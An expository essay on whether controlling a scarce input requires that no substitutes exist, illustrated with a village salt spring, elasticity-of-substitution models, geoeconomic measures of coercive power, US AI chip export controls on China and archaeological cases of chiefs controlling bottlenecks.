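# Whether controlling a scarce input requires the absence of substitutes

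## What it means to control a scarce input

Controlling a scarce input means having the power to decide who gets it, how much and on what terms. An input is anything people use to make or do something else, as fishermen use salt to cure a catch. Economists study this power as monopoly or, when governments use it to coerce foreigners, as geoeconomics. Archaeologists study it to explain how some people in early societies gained power over others. It also matters in artificial intelligence (AI) policy, because the United States restricts exports of advanced AI processors to China. In each field, some people object that those denied the input can make it themselves, find it elsewhere or use something else, so nobody really controls it. The question is whether control requires the absence of substitutes and, if not, how good, plentiful and quick to arrive a substitute must be before control fails.

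Suppose one man owns a village's only good salt spring. Poorer salt is free on a lakeshore a day's walk away. The villagers need salt to keep their autumn catch through the winter. A household with spring salt ends the year twenty days' labour better off than one with no salt, before it pays the owner anything. A household that uses lakeshore salt makes two trips a year, which take four days of walking, and loses another two days' worth of fish because the salt is bad, so it ends the year fourteen days better off than one with no salt. The figures are invented, but they show that we can't say whether the owner controls the salt until we specify what he wants.

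### Four aims of control

If he simply wants a higher price, he can charge each household up to six days' labour a year, the difference between twenty and fourteen. Above that, the household walks to the lake. Without the lakeshore he could have charged up to twenty days, so he loses most of his possible income to the poorer salt but still earns a decent one.

He may instead want denial, which means preventing a target from having a capability at all. Suppose he has quarrelled with one family and wants it to have no cured fish. His plan fails because the family can walk to the lakeshore and still keep fourteen of its twenty days.

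Delay, a more modest aim, means making the target reach a capability later than it otherwise would. Fetching salt from the lake takes two days. If fresh fish rots in one day, a family that the owner turns away on the morning of the first big catch loses that catch, though it will have salt for the next. The value of this delay to the owner depends on what the owner gains by being early. If a trader comes through once and buys from whoever has cured fish ready, a two-day lead may be enough.

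The last aim is leverage, the concessions a holder can extract by threatening to cut supply. The owner might demand that a family back him in a dispute over grazing land. In *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025) explain that the target of such a threat refuses if it would lose more by complying than it would if the holder carried out the threat. In the village, the threatened loss is six days' labour, so a family that values its grazing at ten days will refuse. Clayton and colleagues complain that economists too often equate economic power with the ability to charge a mark-up, which is only one of the things a powerful seller can demand. They prefer the political scientist Robert Dahl's 1957 definition, on which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do.

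The model implies that price and leverage come out of the same six days, so an owner who already charges five days has only one left to use as a threat.

With the heap of grey salt available, the owner can no longer block others by withholding the input, and can get at most six days, rather than twenty, through price or leverage. The owner can still cause a two-day delay.

Governments seldom restrict a good to raise its price, but they do pursue the other three aims of leverage, denial and delay. In *How to Fight an Economic War*, Fishman (2026) sorts sanctions and export controls by whether they are meant to stigmatize a government, to weaken it by denying it technology, capital or markets, or to coerce it into changing its conduct. Stigmatizing a government doesn't require control over anything, and coercion corresponds to leverage. Weakening covers both denial and delay, but his own example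 shows why the two should be kept separate. He quotes Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, who said the purpose of the chip controls against China was to keep "as large of a lead as possible". A lead is an amount of time, or of capability at a given time, so a policy that seeks one can succeed even if everybody expects the rival to reach the same capability eventually.

The aims can also conflict. Fishman argues that if Washington wants to deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan, it should let China grow more dependent on American technology and hold the threat of a cut-off in reserve. If it wants to weaken China beforehand so that an invasion is less likely to succeed, it should cut supply now. Some Trump administration officials have argued for tighter limits and others for getting China "addicted" to American chips, and each position is defensible given its aim.

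### Four kinds of substitute

The lakeshore is another source of salt, though a worse one. The villagers could also avoid the owner by preserving their fish with a different material, wood smoke. They could get the salt's service without buying salt by paying a neighbour who still buys it from the spring to cure their catch in his tub. Or they could meet the final purpose, food in winter, by buying fish already cured by a village downstream with its own salt.

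The owner can threaten to stop supplying the neighbour who has the tub, because that neighbour still needs the spring. The same threat would not work against smoke or the village downstream.

All four have counterparts among AI chips, which are processors built for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. The best-known type is the graphics processing unit (GPU). *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), explains that a GPU can do many calculations at the same time, unlike a traditional computer processor. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which very few firms make, is memory stacked in layers close to the processor to keep it supplied with data. Compute is the amount of calculation available or used, counted in operations. Training is the calculation that produces a model. A developer runs large amounts of text,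 images or other data through the chips to adjust the model's parameters, a long list of numbers, until the model does its task well. The weights are the parameters that set how strongly different inputs affect the output. Inference is the calculation that runs the finished model each time someone asks it a question. A developer can keep the weights private and sell access to the model, or publish them for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model. Anyone who downloads the weights skips the original training but still needs hardware for inference.

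The counterparts are then these:

- **Another source of the same good:** AI chips that Chinese companies make.
- **A different material:** older chips, a weaker product that users can put to the same work, usually in larger numbers.
- **Another way to obtain the service:** cloud rental, in which a user pays for time on chips that sit in someone else's data centre.
- **Another route to the final purpose:** open-weight models, for which somebody else has already done the training.

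The fit is imperfect in places. An older chip differs less from a newer one than smoke does from salt, but it is still a different product that does the same job. An open-weight model only partly replaces a chip. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes how countries and organizations without GPUs can download smaller versions of such models, run them on conventional servers and adapt them to local needs, and claims that they "partially" bypass the hardware barrier. They get a working model but not the ability to train the next one.

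### The strict claim

Anyone who holds that substitutes rule out control is relying on an argument like this:

1. A holder has control only if the people he excludes cannot get the input's benefit elsewhere.
2. Any substitute supplies that benefit.
3. Therefore control requires that there be no substitutes.

The first premise is similar to the idea on which the sociologist Richard Emerson based a general theory of power. *Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson 1962) argues that one party's dependence on another increases with how much it wants what the other controls, and decreases as the same thing becomes available outside the relationship. Accordingly, the lecture notes *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson’s Theory of Power* attribute to him four ways of reducing another party's advantage, one of which is finding alternatives. But dependence is a matter of degree in Emerson's formula,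 so an alternative lowers it without necessarily eliminating it.

The argument needs "benefit" to mean the same thing in both premises. If it means the whole benefit, all twenty days, the first premise is reasonable but the second is false, because the lakeshore salt supplies only fourteen. If it means some of the benefit, the second premise is true by definition but the first is false, because the spring's owner still collects up to six days' labour from people who could get some benefit elsewhere. A defender can rescue the argument by counting only perfect substitutes, which are equally good, equally cheap and available to everyone at once. The conclusion is then that control requires the absence of perfect substitutes, which is true but leaves open almost every case people argue about.

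"Benefit" hides at least four separate questions:

- **How much?** Lakeshore salt spoils two days' worth of fish that spring salt would have saved.
- **At what cost?** It also takes four days of walking. A family with a donkey might carry a year's supply in one trip and save two of them.
- **For how many?** If the lakeshore yields enough for ten households and the village has forty, the other thirty have no alternative, and the owner can charge them up to the full twenty days.
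- **How soon?** Two days is nothing over a winter and too long for a fish that rots in one.

*Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026), a paper for the Tony Blair Institute, scores a country's exposure by how concentrated supply is, whether substitutes exist, how much switching costs and how long replacement takes. It rates Britain's dependence on Amazon and Microsoft for cloud infrastructure as high, even though other providers exist. The two companies take about 70 to 80 per cent of revenue in the UK market, no other provider offers comparable scale, and fewer than 1 per cent of customers switch in a year.

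The grade can also change from one stage of the same industry to the next. Sim and colleagues find that Singapore's exposure is extremely high in chips and in training the most advanced models, but only moderate in using models. Exposure is lower there because users can switch between models through common software interfaces, and because nobody can take back an open model once its developer has released it. The political scientist Claas Mertens argues in *Geoeconomic Power and Vulnerability* that even one firm's products can differ, so that one may be a potent chokepoint while customers can easily replace the others. Whether China has substitutes for American AI technology is therefore too broad a question to have a useful answer.

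In the economic theory of threats, control is also a matter of degree, which the strict claim leaves out. Clayton and colleagues write that a threat to withhold an input is effective when the target has "little or no substitute input" to turn to. This may be because the holder controls the entire supply, or because the target's production process does not readily accept anything else (economists call this a low elasticity of substitution). Their example is the lithography machines of the Dutch firm ASML, which print the circuits on advanced chips. The threat to keep those machines from China is powerful only to the extent that China cannot buy or build close substitutes.

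### Fishman's conditions for a true chokepoint

A chokepoint is a stage of supply that most users depend on and few holders command; archaeologists, Timothy Earle among them, call it a bottleneck. Writers on policy draw the boundary in different places. The Wilson Center's *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power* counts any concentrated point that wider systems must pass through and where disruption can do damage far beyond the spot. That suits a planner worried about accidents as well as enemies. Fishman wants to know where a deliberate cut-off will work, and he sets three conditions:

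1. A single country, or a coalition of close allies, holds a dominant and concentrated share of the market.
2. Substitutes are unavailable in the short term.
3. The holder can inflict substantial pain on the target while suffering little itself.

He considers a share dominant when it is near 90 per cent. The dollar is used in nearly 90 per cent of foreign exchange transactions, Nvidia has more than 85 per cent of the market for AI chips, and China refines roughly 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. The United States buys only about 13 per cent of the world's imports, so a country that loses the American market can still sell to most of the world. Even in a true chokepoint, other suppliers hold about a tenth of the market. If the strict claim were right, the holder would not have control in any of these three chokepoints.

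The third condition is that the holder does not depend heavily on income from selling the input. China earned about $3.4 billion from exports of rare earths and magnets in 2024. Fishman compares this with an estimate by researchers at the US Geological Survey that losing 30 per cent of the American supply of one rare earth, neodymium, would cost the United States more than $600 billion. In the village, an owner who lives off his salt sales could not turn everybody away for long, even if he owned the lakeshore.

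The second condition bears most directly on substitutes, and it requires much less than their absence. Fishman compares medical masks with rare earths. In January 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its masks from China, and domestic producers met less than a tenth of demand. When Beijing curbed exports to protect its own supply, American stores ran out, and health authorities discouraged the public from wearing masks so that doctors and nurses would have them. By the summer masks were plentiful, and within a year of the outbreak American factories had quadrupled their N95 output. Fishman concludes that masks were never a chokepoint. By contrast, a rare-earth mine typically takes nine years to reach production. The US Treasury secretary's hopeful estimate is that China's hold could be broken in two years, and Fishman considers even that a long time to stay exposed.

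His dividing line must therefore fall somewhere between about half a year and two years, though he does not say where. No single length would fit every case, because the right one depends on the aim. A government withholding masks to force a concession out of Washington would have had only a few months before the threat lost its force. A government that wanted hospitals to go short during the first wave of the epidemic would have needed no longer than that. If the aim is delay, substitutes need to be unavailable only for as long as the lead is worth having, but even a severe short-term shortage is not enough for permanent denial.

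## How good a substitute must be to weaken control

Grey salt from the lakeshore cut the spring owner's top price from twenty days' labour to six. That price was easy to calculate because every household found the grey salt equally inferior and could carry home as much as it liked. More often, a user can replace a little of a controlled input easily but finds each further replacement harder. Economists therefore measure a substitute's quality with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which users cut their use of one input, relative to the others, when its relative price rises by 1 per cent. At zero, users need the inputs in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs one frame and two wheels. The higher the elasticity, the closer the inputs are to being interchangeable.

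### How far a restriction raises the price

Alfred Marshall, in *Principles of Economics* (1890), considered what happens when plasterers, one of several trades that builders need for a house, restrict their labour. Nobody wants plasterers for their own sake, so what builders will pay them depends on what people will pay for houses and on what the other trades cost. Marshall gave four conditions under which restricting such an input raises its price sharply:

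1. Builders can't do without it, and no good substitute is available at a moderate price.
2. Buyers of the finished product will pay a good deal more rather than go without.
3. The input makes up only a small part of the product's cost.
4. The suppliers of the other inputs give way. If bricklayers can't find other work and can't afford to stay idle, they accept lower pay, which leaves more of the price of the house for the plasterers.

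Marshall thought builders could limit plasterers' wages by avoiding plaster, or by getting people outside the trade to do the work "tolerably well and at a moderate price".

A short formula covers everything on Marshall's list except the bricklayers. Assume that users can buy more or less of the other inputs without moving their price. Let *k* be the controlled input's share of the product's cost, *s* the elasticity of substitution, and *n* the elasticity of demand for the product, meaning the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when its price rises by 1 per cent. Then

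elasticity of demand for the input = (1 − *k*)*s* + *kn*

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2017) call this the "fundamental law of factor demand". To derive it, suppose the controlled input's price rises by 1 per cent. The product now costs *k* per cent more to make, so buyers take *kn* per cent less of it and makers need that much less of every input. Makers also lower the ratio of the controlled input to the others by *s* per cent, but they do this partly by using more of the others, so for a given output their use of the controlled input falls by only (1 − *k*)*s* per cent.

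Suppose an input makes up a tenth of the product's cost (*k* = 0.1) and *n* = 1.5. If substitutes are poor, say *s* = 0.2, the elasticity is 0.18 + 0.15 = 0.33, so a 10 per cent cut in supply raises the price by about 10/0.33, or 30 per cent, and the holder's revenue by about 17 per cent. If substitutes are good, say *s* = 5, the elasticity is 4.65, and the same cut raises the price by about 2 per cent and lowers revenue by about 8 per cent. With these values of *k* and *n*, restricting supply raises revenue only if *s* is below about 0.94. A holder that saves costs by supplying less could gain at somewhat higher values of *s*, but only from a small restriction.

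John Hicks corrected Marshall's claim about small inputs in *The Theory of Wages* (1932). As Peirson (1988) puts Hicks's revision in *The Importance of Being Unimportant*, a small share of cost helps the holder only when the elasticity of demand for the product is greater than the elasticity of substitution. In other words, replacing the input must be harder than giving up the product. When the elasticity of demand is the smaller of the two, a large share helps the holder instead. In the formula, raising *k* shifts weight from *s* to *n*. With poor substitutes (*s* = 0.2), a 10 per cent cut in supply raises the input's price by 30 per cent if it is a tenth of cost but by only 12 per cent if it is half. With good substitutes (*s* = 5), the figures are about 2 and 3 per cent. The order changes because a maker can replace a tenth of a minor input with a small addition to everything else, whereas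 replacing a tenth of an input that makes up half the cost takes a large one.

Pemberton (1989), in *Marshall's Rules for Derived Demand*, objects that even the corrected rules hold only in special cases, because the cost share *k* changes as prices change. The objection is right, but in this example it doesn't weaken the case that the holder has power. If *s* stays at 0.2 and the cost share adjusts, a 10 per cent cut in supply raises the price by about 36 per cent rather than 30. The formula's error is much greater for larger cuts. Scaling up its answer implies that halving the supply would raise the price by 150 per cent, but the exact calculation puts the new price at nearly five times the old one. With *s* = 5, the exact calculation for the same cut gives a rise of only 16 per cent. Looking only at small cuts therefore understates how much the quality of the substitute matters.

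### What a target can still produce

A government that wants denial cares less about the price than about what the target can make without the input. The usual tool here is a constant-elasticity production function, a formula for output in which the elasticity of substitution is the same however much of each input the producer has. With equal weights on the controlled input *X* and everything else, *Z*, it is

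output = (½*X*^*r* + ½*Z*^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = (*s* − 1)/*s*

When *s* is 1, this becomes the square root of *XZ*. One unit of each input gives an output of 1. *X* is then taken away while *Z* stays at 1.

| Share of the controlled input removed | Output, *s* = 0.5 | Output, *s* = 1 | Output, *s* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Nine tenths | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Ninety-nine hundredths | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
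| All | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |

The quality of a target's substitutes matters most when the target loses all or nearly all of the input. If it loses half, their quality hardly affects output. If it loses nine tenths, good substitutes leave it with almost three times the output that bad ones would, and if it loses everything, whether it can produce anything depends on them. How a target copes with a moderate shortage is therefore a poor guide to how it would cope with a total one.

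If the elasticity of substitution is 1 or less, production stops without the input, so denial can succeed completely. If it is above 1, the target can still produce something, and even a perfect blockade only weakens it. An elasticity of 1 is therefore the closest thing economics has to a threshold above which denial fails. Having "no substitutes" means an elasticity of zero, which is well below that threshold.

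Leaks matter too, especially when substitutes are poor. If *s* = 0.5, a leak of a tenth of the original supply raises the target from 0 to 0.18. If *s* = 5, the same leak raises it from 0.42 to 0.51. A holder has the most to gain from control when the target lacks good substitutes, but also the most to lose from smuggling.

So far the target has had a fixed amount of *Z*. If it can get more, it may be able to compensate for a worse substitute by using more of it. With *s* = 5, a target with none of the controlled input recovers its full output by using about 2.4 times as much of everything else. With *s* = 0.5 and a tenth of the controlled input, no amount of the substitute would raise output above 0.2.

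These figures depend on the elasticity staying constant, which is a strong assumption. Economists mostly estimate elasticities from ordinary movements in prices and trade, when users give up their least valuable uses first. The last uses are often the hardest to replace. A village could halve its salt use by curing fewer fish, but people still need some salt in their diet. The bottom row of the table is therefore an extrapolation for nearly any real good, and it probably overstates how well the substitute works.

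### Other makers of the same good

Someone also has to supply the substitute, which is often the same good from another producer. To study how much control a firm keeps when many independent producers supply part of the market, economists use a model of a dominant firm and a competitive fringe. The fringe consists of producers too small to affect the price. Each sells as much as is profitable at whatever price the dominant firm sets.

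Let total demand at price *p* be *D*(*p*) and the fringe's supply be *S*(*p*). The dominant firm gets what is left:

dominant firm's sales = *D*(*p*) − *S*(*p*)

If it raises the price by 1 per cent, it loses sales in two ways. Buyers purchase *d* per cent less in total, where *d* is the elasticity of market demand, and the fringe sells *e* per cent more, where *e* is the fringe's elasticity of supply. If the dominant firm has a share *m* of the market, the fringe has 1 − *m*. Adding the two losses and expressing them as a percentage of the dominant firm's own sales gives

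elasticity facing the dominant firm = [*d* + (1 − *m*)*e*] / *m*

A seller who wants the most profit raises its price until the gain on each unit no longer makes up for the units it loses. At that point the markup, measured as a fraction of the price, equals 1 divided by the elasticity the seller faces. With *d* = 1.5 and *e* = 2, the results are:

| Dominant firm's market share | Elasticity it faces | Markup as a share of price | Price as a multiple of cost |
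|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 1.5 | 67 per cent | 3.0 |
| 90 per cent | 1.9 | 53 per cent | 2.1 |
| 50 per cent | 5.0 | 20 per cent | 1.25 |

The holder loses a great deal when it gives up the first tenth of the market, but with the remaining 90 per cent it still charges more than twice its cost, and with half the market it charges 25 per cent above cost. It can therefore keep control over price even when many small producers supply much of the market.

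The fringe's ability to expand matters as much as its size. Suppose the small producers can't increase their output, so that *e* = 0. A dominant firm with half the market then faces an elasticity of 3 and charges 50 per cent above cost. If they can instead expand very easily, with *e* = 30, a dominant firm with 90 per cent of the market faces an elasticity of 5, the same as the half-share firm in the table, and can charge only 25 per cent above cost. Fishman was therefore right to add a condition about the short term to his 90 per cent share, because a holder considering a restriction needs to know which suppliers would appear at a higher price, and market share covers only those selling at today's price.

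Whether a holder can deny an input to a country depends on how much other producers supply relative to that country's needs, rather than to the whole market. If the holder controls 90 per cent of world supply, the remaining tenth may cover everything a small country needs, provided the other producers will sell to it, but it can't meet the needs of a country that buys a third of the world's supply.

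### The cellophane fallacy

The US Supreme Court made a well-known mistake in *United States v. du Pont* (1956) by looking at whether buyers used substitutes without doing these calculations. The chemical company du Pont made about three-quarters of the cellophane sold in the United States, and the government accused it of monopolizing the trade. The Court's majority saw that food packers moved between cellophane, foil, waxed paper and other wrappings, and that cellophane made up less than a fifth of all flexible wrapping. It therefore treated all flexible wrapping as the market and found that du Pont had no monopoly.

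Buyers' willingness to switch at the current price can be misleading, because a monopolist raises its price until substitutes begin to compete. Suppose buyers take 100 − 10*p* rolls at a price of *p* dollars and each roll costs $2 to make. Competing sellers would charge $2 and sell 80 rolls. A monopolist charges $6, sells 40 and earns $160. If it raised its price another 5 per cent, to $6.30, it would sell 37 rolls and earn about $159. An investigator who sees that the monopolist can't profitably charge more than $6 may conclude that substitutes limit its power, even though it already charges three times its cost. With the same tastes and alternatives, buyers would reduce their purchases by 0.25 per cent if the price rose 1 per cent from $2, but by 1.5 per cent if it rose 1 per cent from $6.

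Critics call this inference the cellophane fallacy. An investigator can avoid it by asking whether buyers would still switch if the price were close to cost, which requires evidence on costs or on prices before the seller gained its position. The same problem arises in the spring owner's village. If he charges a little over six days' labour for salt, some families will walk to the lake instead, and a visitor who sees them can't tell whether supplying the salt takes the owner five days' labour or half a day's.

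Recognizing the fallacy only removes one argument against control. It doesn't prove that du Pont had a harmful monopoly, or that every seller whose customers use substitutes has control, since some of those sellers do face good substitutes. That argument against control is even weaker for cut-offs. People denied an input turn to whatever is left, however bad, so their use of substitutes shows very little about how much they have lost.

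### Measuring one state's power over another

A state that threatens to cut supplies wants to know how much the target would lose after making the best of its alternatives. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) measure this loss in a way that they can estimate from trade data. They define one country's power over another as the log of the target's profits if it keeps the inputs, minus the log of its profits if it loses them and rearranges production as well as it can. The result is roughly the fraction of its profits that the target would lose. It sets an upper limit on what the holder can demand, as six days' labour did in the village.

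For a single sector, and leaving out the target's own production, Simonovska (2026), in *Discussion of “Geoeconomic Pressure”*, writes the measure in one line, which rearranges to

power = [β / (1 − β)] × [1 / (σ − 1)] × Ω × log[1 / (1 − ω)]

The terms are:

- **ω** is the share of the target's purchases in the sector that the holder controls.
- **Ω** is the share of the target's spending that goes to the sector.
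- **σ** is the elasticity of substitution between suppliers. It must exceed 1 here, and the closer it is to 1, the worse the alternatives.
- **β** describes returns to scale. Clayton and colleagues set it at 0.8, which makes the first bracket equal to 4.

For goods they use an elasticity of 6, in line with much of the trade literature. For finance, where they think good alternatives are hard to find, they use 1.78. The table below applies the formula to an invented target that spends 1 per cent of its budget on the sector.

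| Share the holder controls | Profit lost, σ = 1.78 | Profit lost, σ = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 3.5 per cent | 0.6 per cent |
| 85 per cent | 9.3 per cent | 1.5 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 11 per cent | 1.8 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 14 per cent | 2.4 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 21 per cent | 3.6 per cent |

The holder's power climbs steeply as its control of supply nears 100 per cent, because power depends on the share it doesn't control and rises by the same amount each time that share halves. Going from 90 to 95 per cent control therefore adds as much power as going from nothing to 50. As the uncontrolled share shrinks to nothing, the price of the substitute bundle rises without limit, because users would not give up the input entirely at any finite price.

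The two columns also show that good substitutes can reduce a holder's power by more than a large share increases it. A holder of 99 per cent of a sector where σ is 6 has about as much power as a holder of half a sector where σ is 1.78.

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) put the practical point more strongly in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*. They write that a target must accept whatever terms the holder demands when the holder has 95 per cent of the market, but that at 85 per cent the target has meaningful options and leverage "dissipates rapidly". Under the one-line formula, the holder loses a little over a third of its power between 95 and 85 per cent. That is a large loss for ten points of market share, but the holder still has nearly three times the power it would have at 50 per cent. The formula better supports their claim that if China built a rival financial system,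 most of the damage to American power would come as the rival's share rose from 1 to 10 per cent. Those nine points reduce American power more than the next forty would.

In calculating these numbers, Clayton and colleagues treat each target as too small to affect world prices. It can therefore buy as much as it likes from the remaining suppliers at the same price, as if the fringe could expand without limit. This assumption favours the target, because a 10 per cent alternative is worth much less if the other suppliers are at capacity or a large country suddenly needs them. They also describe their horizon as the medium run, after producers have had time to adjust, so the measure doesn't capture the first shock of a cut-off.

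The fuller version of the measure includes the target's own production, and an elasticity of 1 is again the dividing line. Clayton and colleagues assume that home production is only half as good a substitute for foreign supplies as foreign supplies are for each other. This gives an elasticity of 3 for goods and 0.89 for finance. If a country that buys 30 per cent of its goods abroad lost all of them, its overall goods prices would rise by about 20 per cent, which is painful but limited. In finance, where the elasticity is below 1, the loss has no upper limit as the holder approaches complete control. The difference between the two sectors therefore depends heavily on the figure for finance, which Clayton and colleagues say comes from noisy estimates.

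### What the estimates show

Using data for 2019, Clayton and colleagues find that the United States draws much of its power from financial services, while China draws nearly all of its power from manufactured goods. When they include each country's partners, the American coalition, which includes the euro area, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, often controls more than 80 or 90 per cent of the foreign financial services that a country buys. Adding allies raises power by more than the extra market share would suggest, because buyers could otherwise have turned to those allies.

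Among the countries shown as targets, China is the one over which America has the least power, with or without the coalition, because it can fall back on its huge domestic production. This should reassure Beijing only so much, because the main estimates combine all goods and non-financial services. Such averages can hide particular inputs that one country dominates, as the paper notes for rare earths.

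Russia illustrates how a small alternative can weaken control. An earlier version of *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2024) traces how Russia prepared for sanctions after it seized Crimea in 2014. Before then, the American coalition provided a steady 94 per cent of the financial services Russia bought abroad. By 2021 its share had fallen to 84 per cent. China's share rose from about half of 1 per cent in 2013 to 6.2 per cent, and Singapore's from 1 to 2.3 per cent. The paper estimates that the coalition's financial power over Russia roughly halved.

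In the formula, the ten-point drop accounts for a fall of only 35 to 40 per cent, so the rest presumably comes from changes in how much Russia spent on finance, especially foreign finance. Clayton and colleagues also admit that the data are noisy. They think the change helps to explain why the sanctions of 2022 did less damage than many expected. They may well be right, but Russia's exports also helped. In *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, they note that China and India went on buying Russian oil and gas in large quantities. A country with plenty of export income can bear a bad payments system more easily, so we can't tell from Russia's case how much protection the 10 per cent alternative gave by itself.

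### Whether governments aim at inputs without good substitutes

In *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) show how a holder can get round a good substitute for one input by threatening to withhold several inputs at once. For example, a bank that could find another payments network may have nowhere else to buy its software. Clayton and his co-authors call an input strategic if many producers use it, it adds a lot of value and its substitutes are poor.

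The holder of a scarce input can also try to make the substitute less attractive. In *The Great Game*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) model two great powers that sell to each other and compete for influence over other countries. If a third country can replace American technology with Chinese technology, it has less to fear from an American threat. The United States then has a reason to withhold inputs from China's industry, even if it loses profitable sales, so that China's products appeal less to other countries. This motive is strongest when the two powers' exports are close substitutes and fades when they serve different needs. In this model, a good substitute supplied by a rival can lead a government to restrict its exports more, to protect its leverage over third countries.

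In *Geoeconomic Pressure*, Clayton, Coppola and colleagues (2026) tested whether governments choose their targets this way. They used language models to read companies' earnings calls and analysts' reports and record which firms described being affected by export controls, sanctions or tariffs. They then compared American controls on China with their measure of power, industry by industry, and concluded that the United States aims at chokepoints. Simonovska, discussing the paper, reports that American firms in the industries where the United States has the most leverage are about 2.8 times as likely to face export controls as those in the median industry. The researchers calculated leverage from 2018 trade figures, before most of the controls, so the controls can't have produced the pattern by changing trade.

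The result is suggestive, but it depends on which firms report being affected by a control. In a high-leverage industry, China buys heavily from American suppliers, so those suppliers have more sales to lose and more reason to discuss a control with investors, even if Washington ignored substitutes when choosing its targets. The semiconductor supply chain also accounts for 45 per cent of the export-control pressure that Clayton and colleagues found worldwide. If a government restricted chips for military reasons, and chips happened to have poor substitutes, the pattern would be much the same.

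Simonovska and Ahmad Lashkaripour examine whether a buyer's dependence invites restrictions. Using more than 4,000 export measures by 146 economies, together with records of restrictions on raw materials and staple crops, they estimate how the risk to American imports of a product rises with dependence on foreign supply. Their preferred estimate implies that doubling the import share raises the risk by about 31 per cent, though anything from about 4 to 66 per cent would fit the data. The data cover many kinds of export taxes, quotas and licences, and not all were aimed at another economy's weak points. Governments often use such measures to keep scarce goods at home, as Beijing did with masks in 2020.

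## How archaeologists explain control of valued goods

Where a society left no records of prices or trade, archaeologists can't estimate an elasticity of substitution, but they can follow a good's commodity chain, the steps that take it from raw material to use, and look for a step that one person could have owned. Timothy Earle, an American archaeologist, attributes the power of early leaders to their control of such bottlenecks. *Political Economy in Prehistory* (Earle and Spriggs 2015) sets out the theory and applies it to Pacific islands.

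The owner of a bottleneck can limit other people's access to it and demand labour, rent or goods in return. He can then feed warriors to defend the bottleneck, managers to run it and priests to justify his ownership. Some bottlenecks exist because of geography, such as a small area of unusually productive land. Leaders create others, for example by building a fort above a trade route. Often there was no bottleneck that anyone could control, and Earle and Spriggs regard the rise of powerful chiefs as exceptional.

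### Staple finance and wealth finance

Leaders can finance their power in two ways. In staple finance, they collect food and labour. Farming families eat most of what they grow, so the commodity chain is short and land is the only practical thing to control. In wealth finance, leaders collect valuables, such as ornaments and fine weapons, and use them to reward followers and mark rank. Valuables often pass through many hands, so leaders can intervene at more points.

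Earle and Spriggs write that the constriction at a bottleneck is "relative, never absolute", and give an example from each kind of finance. A chief who owns irrigated land can demand labour from the farmers who use it, but if he demands too much they can move to a less demanding chief or start their own farms, so his control depends on how hard it is for them to leave. A chief may also support a few gifted potters, whose decorated pots mark high rank. If the technique is simple enough for other potters to make copies that serve as well, he loses much of his control over the pots.

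Control therefore depends on how much worse off people would be with the alternative, as it did for the owner of the salt spring. Suppose, with invented figures, that an irrigated plot yields 100 baskets of taro a year and a free plot in the hills yields 60. A family that moves, wherever it goes, also loses the equivalent of 10 baskets a year. The chief can then take up to 50 baskets a year before the family does better by leaving. If a neighbouring chief offers equally good irrigated land for 10 baskets a year, the limit falls to 20. If there is no such neighbour and settlers take the better hill plots, leaving only those that yield 40, the limit rises to 70, even though the chief's own land yields no more than before.

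The chief also loses when a family leaves, because irrigated land produces nothing without labour. His bargaining position is stronger where other families are waiting for the plot.

### Three Pacific sequences

Starting about 3,300 years ago, the Lapita people spread from the Bismarck archipelago, near New Guinea, as far as Samoa. They fished, hunted and gardened on land that was probably open to everyone, so a leader had little chance to collect staples. Their valuables were above all pots covered in fine stamped patterns. Archaeologists traced the origins of 112 vessels found at one site in Vanuatu. Only 12 came from elsewhere, and those were no finer than the local ones. Shell ornaments and feathers also had many sources. The best pots probably still brought their owners some distinction, but Earle and Spriggs find no effective bottleneck in any of these goods. Leaders may have had partial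 control over long voyages, because these required seagoing canoes and trained crews.

Vanuatu's later history varied from island to island. At first, empty land was plentiful, so people could leave an overbearing leader. On Aneityum, in the south, farming on the slopes later washed soil into the lowlands, where farmers built irrigation canals. Chiefs claimed these improved lands and collected rent in food. In much of the north, ambitious men instead gained rank by killing specially raised pigs at feasts. Owners knocked out the pigs' upper canines so that the lower tusks grew into full circles, and fed the animals by hand to protect them. Anyone with enough food and labour could compete, and the resulting hierarchies were small and unstable.

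Hawai'i went furthest towards central rule. Polynesians settled it about 1,000 years ago, and without malaria to limit it, the population grew until it filled the good land. Chiefs controlled the most productive irrigated fields, a small fraction of the total area, and used the surplus to support conquest and build religious monuments. Even there, farmers moved between communities when a chief's demands became extreme, and some worked small irrigated plots in remote valleys, largely out of his sight.

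The three histories are consistent with the idea that power grows as people stand to lose more by leaving, but they are a weak test of it. Earle and Spriggs acknowledge that the evidence is inadequate to test their models fully. Nobody can measure what a family on Aneityum would have lost by moving, and we don't know how much of a Hawaiian chief's control came from scarce land and how much from his warriors. Conquest broke local communities' rights to their land and presumably left farmers with fewer independent chiefs to move to.

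### Who could control copper and tin

Bronze made better tools and weapons than earlier materials, but most regions where people wanted it lacked copper or tin, and deposits of the two metals often lay far apart. A would-be ruler could try to control bronze at the mine, on the boats, along the route or in the smith's workshop. At each point, his power depended on whether buyers could find another mine, boat, route or smith.

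In *Maritime Mode of Production*, Ling, Earle and Kristiansen (2018) argue that chiefs in Bronze Age Scandinavia gained power mainly through boats. Scandinavia imported all its bronze from the south between about 1700 and 500 BC. North-western Jutland, in modern Denmark, had productive farms but little timber, while the coasts of Sweden and Norway had timber for boats. Chiefs with large farms could use their surplus food to finance boats and crews, then keep or distribute the metal that came back. They could control metal without owning a mine, because their neighbours could get it only through someone who could finance a voyage.

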